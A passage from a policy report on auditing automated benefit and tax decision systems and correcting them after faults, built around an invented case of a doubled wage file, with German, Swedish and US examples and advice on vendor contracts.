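Shallow checks also make the software look better than it is. Suppose 100 returns in a sample of 1,000 contain errors, and the software flags 60 of them. A full check finds all 100, so the agency learns that the software missed 40. If officials look only at the flagged points, they find the same 60 errors as the software, and it appears to have missed none. In Germany, this could affect decisions well beyond one state, because federal and state working groups rely mostly on the random cases when they adjust the software's rules.

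The underlying data were also poor. In almost 40 per cent of the cases the auditors examined, staff had recorded taxpayers' information incorrectly, often in the wrong field. They had also failed to mark which figures they changed. Without that record, nobody can reliably count how often officials corrected a return, or tell what the taxpayer originally claimed.

The state tax office assessed the system mainly by the average extra tax that the random checks brought in. The auditors objected that this average does not show the reasons for the changes. It also leaves out the harm to people who paid too much, as does HMRC's count of losses prevented.

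The state tax office replied that most of the cases predated new staff training, and that officials were now changing more returns after a random check. The auditors accepted that the office had begun work on more thorough checks. They still wanted written standards for those checks, under which officials should not ignore small amounts or accept a claim just because it sounded plausible. They also wanted each section head to sign off the random cases.

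Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar problems. In May 2022, Bavaria's parliament asked the state government to fix the defects in its income tax risk system and report back by 30 November, according to the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, the state's audit office. By that deadline, the law had required random checks for almost six years.

### Sweden, and the risk of paperwork

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in July 2018, gave agencies a general permission to automate decisions, but the provision that allows this does not require them to check the results. In 2020 the Swedish National Audit Office examined automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner driving permits. It found that automation had made the agencies more efficient, but that they did too little to check whether the decisions were right. The AI Act will not add a duty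 to check decisions that depend on simple rules.

Auditors found weak checking both where the law required a random sample and where it did not. This gives some support to the worry that a legal duty will mainly produce paperwork. Proper checks also take a lot of staff time. If each of Rhineland-Palatinate's 26,000 returns took two hours to check fully, the work would occupy more than 30 people for a year. A manager with a backlog has a reason to let staff check faster, and the records will still show that they checked every selected case.

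A binding duty still seems worth having. Because German law called for comprehensive checks, the auditors could hold tax offices to that standard, and parliament could demand improvements. Agencies that evaluate their software voluntarily can stop, as the US Social Security Administration did with Insight.

The monitoring duty would work better if it covered results as well as activity. A law could require each agency to publish its estimated share of wrong decisions, including wrongful refusals, and the sample size. Germany restricts publication of details of its risk system to avoid helping people evade tax, but an overall error rate would not reveal which claims the software flags.

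Someone outside the agency should then re-examine part of the sample, as federal staff do for food assistance in the United States, so that an agency can't lower its published error rate by checking less carefully. The second check can be small. If 5 per cent of 300 cases that the agency had passed as correct were wrong, a careful reviewer would find about 15 errors.

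## From a finding to a corrected system

Under Finnish law, an agency must correct a fault without delay and record its effects, but it has to work out how. If it hurries, it may fix the software but leave thousands of people with the old decision. An agency can prepare by settling the order of work and who makes each decision.

The most detailed recent advice seems to come from advocates. *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* (2026), from the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, covers what US states should build and write into contracts before the Medicaid work requirements start. The Hub is a joint effort by the non-profit Upturn, Legal Aid of Arkansas and the National Health Law Program. The procedure below uses some of the guide's advice.

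| Step | Decision | Who decides | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the alert | Is there a fault? | Monitoring team | A random sample, re-examined from the original evidence |
| 2. Stop the harm | What to pause, and for whom? | Duty manager for terminations, notices and debt recovery; head of the programme for payments | The sample result and the cost of waiting |
| 3. Find the cause | Which data, rule or procedure is wrong? | Technical lead and policy lawyer together | A wrong decision that staff can reproduce |
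| 4. Find the people affected | Who gets a remedy? | Head of the programme | A recalculation of every decision the fault could have changed |
| 5. Correct the fault | What to change? | Owner of the data, rule or procedure | The confirmed cause and the text of the law |
| 6. Test | Is the correction ready? | Someone who did not write it | Results for invented households and old cases |
| 7. Restart in stages | How many cases to run next? | Head of the programme | Outcomes of the previous stage |
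| 8. Check the indicator | Is the incident over? | Monitoring team | Counts within their limits, and a remedy for everyone on the list |
| 9. Record the change | What to keep and publish? | Head of the programme | Dates, versions, numbers affected and approvals |

### An income file loaded twice

Suppose a state pays $300 a month to households with a monthly income below $2,600. It processes renewals for 20,000 households each month, and about 600 of them normally get a termination notice with the reason code "income too high". On the night of 2 March, a scheduled job loads the monthly file of wages from employers. The connection drops just as the job finishes, so the job restarts and loads the file again. The software adds the two copies together, so a household that earns $1,600 a month appears to earn $3,200. That night the software creates 2,400 termination notices, of which 1,800 are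 wrong.

The upper control limit for this code is about 672, so the monitoring team gets an alert the next morning. The team draws 20 of the 2,400 cases at random and compares the recorded income with payslips. In 15 of them, the recorded income is exactly twice the true figure. That suggests about 1,800 wrong notices, although with such a small sample the number could plausibly be from 1,200 to 2,200. This estimate is good enough for the team to ask the duty manager to act.

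### What to stop

The agency's printing contractor posts 800 letters a day. By the time the team has confirmed the fault, the first 800 have gone out, about 600 of them wrong. The duty manager tells the contractor to hold the other 1,600. Holding letters is easier in some systems than in others. *The Shape of Eligibility Systems*, by the US Digital Service, a federal technology team, explains that renewal software often triggers notices directly. Where a separate job creates the notices, staff can delay or cancel them.

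The manager also has to stop the terminations, because holding the letters alone could make things worse. The software has already set the benefits of all 2,400 households to end on 31 March, and 1,600 of them would now lose the money without warning. Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub recommends that states have vendors build an "off switch" that can stop automated decisions for one group or for everyone, and a way to reinstate people in batches.

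Pausing all 2,400 terminations costs the state $180,000 a month, because 600 of the households earn too much to qualify. Letting the terminations go ahead would take $540,000 a month from the 1,800 that do. The state could repay them later, but repayment doesn't reverse an eviction, and Michigan's refunds did not make up for lost homes and cars. Pausing debt recovery is also fairly safe, because the agency can usually collect a valid debt a few months later.

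Stopping payments carries a different risk, because it can withhold money from people who are entitled to it. If the agency stops 1,000 suspect monthly payments of $300 and 300 of them turn out to be wrong, it saves $90,000 a month but withholds $210,000 in correct payments, and some of the people owed that money will be short of food within days. The agency should normally keep paying while it checks, unless it has evidence about a particular payment, for example that it is going to a thief's bank account. A duty manager should therefore be able to pause terminations and recovery immediately, but stopping payments to a whole group should need approval from the head of the programme and a lawyer.

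The agency also has to decide whether to reclaim what it pays the 600 ineligible households during the pause. If it later demands the money without having warned them, the repair will have put those households in debt.

Pausing a process can create new errors. When US states stopped ending Medicaid coverage in 2020, few seem to have planned for requests for information that were still unanswered. USDS found that such a request very often excludes a person, or the whole household, from automatic renewal, even after the request no longer matters. Staff who pause a process should list its open requests and deadlines, then cancel or reset them.

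### Log fields and finding the cause

To find the cause, staff need to see the information the software had when it made the decision. Here is what the log might contain for the household that earns $1,600.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of decision | 2 March, 11.52 p.m. |
| Input version | Wage file 0226, load 1 and load 2 |
| Income used | $3,200 |
| Rule version | 14.2 |
| Rules checked | Lives in the state: yes. Income below $2,600: no |
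| Reason code | Income too high |
| Notice created | 3 March, 1.10 a.m., template 31 |
| Notice posted | 3 March |

The entry for input version shows the fault, because the same file appears twice. If the log held only the income, staff would see a plausible $3,200 and might suspect the rule, the employer or the household. USDS considers it essential for the log to list every rule the software checked and its result. The log also needs separate entries for creating and posting a notice, because on 3 March most of the notices were still in the contractor's queue.

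Staff then reproduce the decision. They run the household through rule version 14.2 with both loads and get a termination, then remove one load and get a renewal. Since nothing else has changed, the second load is the cause. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) calls for every system to make this possible. The agency therefore has to keep old versions of the rules and data, as well as the parameters of any statistical model it uses.

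Many faults come to light through the letters people receive instead of through system logs. Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *Advocates' Guide to Automated Notices* matches what people see in a letter to possible causes in the computer system. According to Digital Government Hub (2025), which summarises the guide, it divides a notice into static, conditional and dynamic parts. Static text is the same in every letter, conditional text appears only in some cases, and dynamic text is filled in from the person's record. The error may come from the eligibility system, the template or the delivery process.

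| Problem in the letter | Part of the letter | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how to appeal | Static | Template | Other letters from the same template |
| A paragraph about immigration papers, sent to a citizen | Conditional | Wrong reason code, or a wrong rule for choosing paragraphs | Whether the code in the log matches the paragraph |
| Income of $3,200 instead of $1,600 | Dynamic | Data in the eligibility system | The input version in the log |
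| A deadline that has already passed | Dynamic text, or delivery | Wrong date calculation, or late posting | The dates when the notice was created and posted |

A static error probably affects everyone who received that template. For example, Texas requires notices of a denial or reduction to cover the right to a hearing and how to appeal, according to Texas HHS's *1300, Notice* (2025). One missing paragraph could therefore make a whole batch defective. In the invented case, the template is fine but the income is wrong, so rewording the letter would not correct the error.

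Caseworkers may be unable to correct such a letter even if they spot the mistake. SSA's *Systems-Generated Notices* (2002) explains that the software for one US disability and old-age benefit wrote letters from the claimant's record, and that local staff could not choose or delete paragraphs and had to correct the record instead.

When automatic renewals fail for many reasons, staff can start by counting the codes that record why each case dropped out. StateScoop reports that Code for America did this in Minnesota. Caseworkers there had been spending an estimated 70 minutes on each Medicaid renewal, and the time fell to 11 minutes after several changes, including more automated case selection and notices.

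### Finding everyone affected

A search for every termination since 2 March with the code "income too high" would return 2,400 households. It would include 600 whose terminations were correct and miss people the doubled income harmed in other ways.

A better look-back starts from the faulty input. It finds every decision in which the software used both copies of wage file 0226, from the second load until staff removed the duplicate. Staff then recalculate each decision with a single copy and the rules in force on the day it was made, and list every result that changes. Today's rules could give the wrong answer if the income limit has changed since.

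| Result of the recalculation | Households | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Termination was wrong | 1,800 | Continue the benefit; write to the 600 who received a letter |
| Termination was correct | 600 | Send a new notice with a new end date |
| Application was wrongly refused | 60 | Approve it from the original date |
| Result does not change | 6,540 | Correct the stored income |

The last group needs no remedy yet, but if the doubled income stays on file, it could cause a wrong decision later or in another programme. USDS notes that data collected for one benefit can trigger a reported change of circumstances in another. The agency in the example finds that its childcare programme has used the same income records to raise 240 families' fees. Those families were not in the query's results because it covered only one programme.

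Some recalculations will be uncertain, for example when a household also has self-employment income. The agency should keep paying these households while it checks each case individually, much as federal officials told states to restore Medicaid to a whole household when they couldn't tell who had wrongly lost it.

No query will find a woman who saw $3,200 in her online account, assumed she no longer qualified and withdrew her renewal. But staff can search for all withdrawals in the days after the second load and phone the people who made them. The agency should also announce the fault publicly. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub wants states to publish each known error, the groups it probably affects and what those groups should do, and to keep the entry online after the error is fixed.

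Staff can test the list by re-examining a random sample of the 11,060 renewals that are not on it. Even if they check 299 and find no errors, about 110 affected households could still be missing from the list, so the phone line for people who think they belong on it should stay open.

### Correcting the fault

Staff remove the second load from all 9,000 records, and programmers change the software to reject a file it has already loaded. Until that change is ready, an employee can compare the number of wage records with the previous month's before the renewals run.

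Because each file has its own number, the software can recognize a repeated file and refuse it. This is safer than deleting any wage record that matches another, which would also catch this fault but could remove real wages. Two people in a household may work for the same employer at the same pay, and deleting one of their wages could make an ineligible household look eligible.

Correcting a fault sometimes means changing the database as well as the rule that checks eligibility. USDS found that many Medicaid databases store eligibility by household, so they cannot record that a child qualifies and her mother does not. This may help explain why some states took more than seven months to correct the household fault.

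### Testing with invented households

Staff should next run invented households, whose correct results they already know, through a copy of the corrected system. A household that earns $1,000 would pass the test even with the fault, because twice its income is still below the $2,600 limit. Only incomes from $1,300 up to the limit reveal the fault. Staff should deliberately load the same file twice and test households at $1,299, $1,300, $2,599 and $2,600, along with one in which two people earn the same wage from the same employer.

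Escher and Banovic (2020) used this approach on a much larger scale in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*. They tested Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website, which predicts whether a household could get each of five kinds of benefit. The state refused to give them the code, so they ran their tests through the public website in four steps.

First, the researchers built 68,983 realistic households from 2017 census survey data, and used other surveys to estimate most of the answers the census lacked. Second, a program entered each household's details into the website and saved the predictions. Third, a researcher trained in law and computer science read the statutes and policy manuals and wrote separate code for the eligibility rules. Fourth, the researchers compared the two sets of results and looked for what the mismatched households had in common.

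| Benefit | Households the website found eligible | Households eligible under the coded rules | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised childcare | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 | Turned every household away |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 | Accepted a family of five with an income of $828,500, when the limit was $55,815 |
| Food assistance | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 | Counted a schoolchild's wages |
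| Cash assistance | 2,266 | Not given | Turned away grandparents raising grandchildren |
| Health coverage | 68,603 | Not given | Sent people over 65 to the wrong insurance scheme |

The ranges arise because the website asked fewer questions than the law requires. For food assistance, Escher and Banovic wrote a strict and a generous version of the rules. The website found fewer households eligible than even the strict version did.

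Researchers traced the food assistance error by changing one fact. A couple in a family of four earned $39,000 a year, below the $41,200 limit, and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The law ignores the wages of a schoolchild who lives with a parent, but the website rejected the family until a researcher set the son's wages to zero. The researchers used the same method to test a question about whether women had had an operation that prevents pregnancy. They resubmitted 9,074 households with the answer changed, and no prediction changed, so the website was asking an intrusive question for no apparent reason.

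The expected answers can also be wrong. Pennsylvania's cash assistance manual still described a programme that had ended on 1 August 2019, a month before the test. A tester who relied on the manual alone would have marked the website wrong for leaving that programme out. Escher and Banovic warn that their method cannot find every error. It works best for fixed rules, such as income limits, and is much less suitable for questions of judgement, such as whether someone meant to deceive. Their results describe a 2019 website that gave advice, so they don't show how many people Pennsylvania wrongly refused.

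An agency can test more thoroughly than outsiders because it can run cases directly through its own code. It can also ask people who know its claimants to suggest cases. CBPP points out that the engineers who usually write these tests may know little about policy or clients' lives, and encourages advocates to take part. Agencies should also test whether a decision reaches the next system correctly. CMS suggested that states test between their eligibility systems and the separate systems that hold Medicaid claims. This could reveal people whose coverage has been restored in one system but still shows as ended in the other.

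Finally, staff rerun a past month of real renewals without sending anything. The corrected software isn't ready if it changes results unrelated to the wage file.

### Restarting in stages

The agency restarts with 500 of April's 20,000 renewals. At the normal rate, about 15 will end in termination, and staff check all of them before any letter goes out. They also check some of the approvals, in case the correction removed income it should have kept. Landau and colleagues add that nobody in a test group should be worse off than under the old system, so anyone whose benefit the software wrongly terminates at this stage should keep it without having to appeal.

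Larger stages can reveal smaller faults. Suppose the correction has a flaw that raises terminations from 3 to 4 per cent of renewals.

| Renewals in the stage | Normal terminations | Upper limit | Terminations with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 | 26 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 150 | 186 | 200 |
| 20,000 | 600 | 672 | 800 |

The first stage's count would probably stay within its limit, so the agency depends on staff checks to find the flaw. The second stage would probably trigger an alert, with at most about 50 wrong terminations instead of the 200 in a full month.

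Caution also costs money, because about 585 of the 19,500 households still waiting no longer qualify but keep receiving $300 a month, or roughly $175,000 in total. Stages of a week or two may be a reasonable compromise, but each must last long enough for letters to arrive and people to call. HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks at 50 a week, then expanded them before most of the new cases had closed.

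The indicator may not return to normal straight away, even if the repair has worked. When the agency issues the 600 correct terminations it delayed in March along with about 600 new ones, the total of about 1,200 will trigger an alert. Staff can avoid this by grouping terminations by the month the renewal was due.

They should also leave the faulty March batch out of the baseline. Including it in the 12 months used to calculate the new limit would raise the average from 600 to 750 and the upper limit to about 2,300. The same fault would then barely trigger an alert, and a fault half the size would not trigger one.

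The incident is over when the count is normal and everyone on the look-back list has a remedy. The record should then state the cause, the start and end times, the old and new versions, who approved each step, how many people the agency has not reached, and how long each step took. Staff should add the invented households to the tests they run before every release.

Other agencies may need the record too. USDS found that state Medicaid systems had most often begun as copies of another state's system, and it saw no sign that states shared corrections with one another. A fault they inherited could therefore remain in one state's system for years after another state has fixed it.

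### Contracts, queues and unclear ownership

A state may know what to change in its system but not have enough contractor hours to change it. At least 25 states have hired Deloitte to build or run benefit eligibility systems, under contracts worth at least $6 billion, according to KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*. States set aside a limited number of hours each year for changes. Florida allowed 12,600 hours, but when it asked about changing its Medicaid notices, Deloitte estimated that the work would take 28,000. Deloitte later offered a narrower version that would take 12,000 hours, nearly the whole year's allowance.

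Whether a problem is classed as a "defect" or a "change request" can affect who pays to fix it. Deloitte says it fixes defects without charge. But Kentucky called a fault that blocked a woman's online Medicaid application a "limitation of the system", and it became a change request, which cost $522,455. A lawyer quickly got the woman's coverage restored, but the fault stayed in the system for ten months.

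In the invented case, the contract may require only that the vendor load the wage file every month. The vendor could argue that rejecting a second copy of the file is a new feature. Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub advises states to define a defect broadly enough to cover choices the vendor makes when the contract is vague. It also suggests giving state staff direct access to the text of notices, so they can reword a letter without buying programming hours.

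The contract should cover correcting past cases as well as fixing the code. In April 2022, Georgia identified a defect that made its system take back too much from people who had received overpayments of food or cash assistance. Some lost their entire monthly benefit. KFF Health News found that a fix went live in February 2024, but that the state needed a separate change request for the mass update to correct existing cases. The defect may have affected more than 25,000 cases.

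Vendors cause only some of the delays. A Deloitte executive told KFF Health News that some changes take a day and that the company often isn't the cause of a delay. States also have to prioritize repairs. Texas considers how many people each problem affects, which is sensible but can leave a rare, severe fault unrepaired for years. The state had 45 temporary workarounds in use in 2023, one of them almost 14 years old. An agency could reserve some hours for faults that wrongly end benefits and release those corrections outside the normal queue.

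Repairs also stall when nobody accepts that there is a fault. Marie Noon, a disabled woman in Michigan, applied for Medicaid in August 2025 and was refused the next month. She paid for her own medicines until the state approved her in January 2026. In NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, her lawyer says the system failed to register her disability although the state already had the information. Deloitte, which runs the system, says it found no anomalies causing routine denials, and the state says it knows of no systemic problem. The lawyer had been unable to get a meeting with officials about the cause.

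In 2024, advocates told Michigan that the system was enrolling disabled people in a plan that covers only family planning and sexual health. The state submitted a change request, and since January 2025 the software has had to consider every other kind of coverage before that plan. A state spokesperson told KFF Health News, whose investigation NPR carried, that the change was "not to correct system errors". An agency that records a change as an improvement has no obvious reason to look for people who received the wrong decision before it. Whoever approves a change should therefore have to state whether the old version could have harmed anyone.

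Alert fatigue can leave errors unrepaired. If the "income too high" alert goes off every January because of annual pay rises, staff may close it without looking when it goes off in March. The agency should record who closed each alert and why, and reset any limit that mostly produces false alarms. It should also separate alerts for events that should never happen, such as loading the same file twice, from other alerts. In the invented case, such an alert could have stopped the renewals before the software created any notices.

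### A route for staff warnings

Caseworkers may notice a fault before any count crosses its limit, but in the Robodebt case staff warnings did not stop the scheme. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has a formal route for such warnings. The IRS's *Evaluating and Reviewing Systemic Issues* (2022) describes how employees and members of the public can report problems that affect many taxpayers through the Systemic Advocacy Management System (SAMS). The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, runs the system and reviews the reports. Its *Help Us Fix “Big Picture” Tax Problems and Advocate for Change* (2024) lists preventing future problems as one of the office's three main tasks, along with protecting taxpayers' rights and helping with individual cases.

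The office uses the reports to analyse trends and assign projects, and may include what it learns in its annual report to Congress. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Continue to Identify and Analyze Systemic Issues* describes how staff also look for trends in the office's own casework and at outreach events. A benefits agency could copy this arrangement, so that a caseworker who saw two doubled incomes on 3 March could report the case numbers to someone outside the programme, who would look for similar cases.

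The Taxpayer Advocate Service tries to fix problems by recommending changes to the IRS or proposing legislation, so even a good report can fail to bring about a correction. Its own process has also had gaps. In February 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) made eleven recommendations in *The Taxpayer Advocate Service Office of Systemic Advocacy* (2025), and the office accepted them all. One was to address staffing problems and reassign reports when reviews fell behind. Another concerned 13 projects that the office had finished while its quality reviews were suspended. TIGTA also told the office to track issues it had closed although the underlying problem remained. A benefits agency can build in this tracking from the start by keeping each report open until the people affected have their money.
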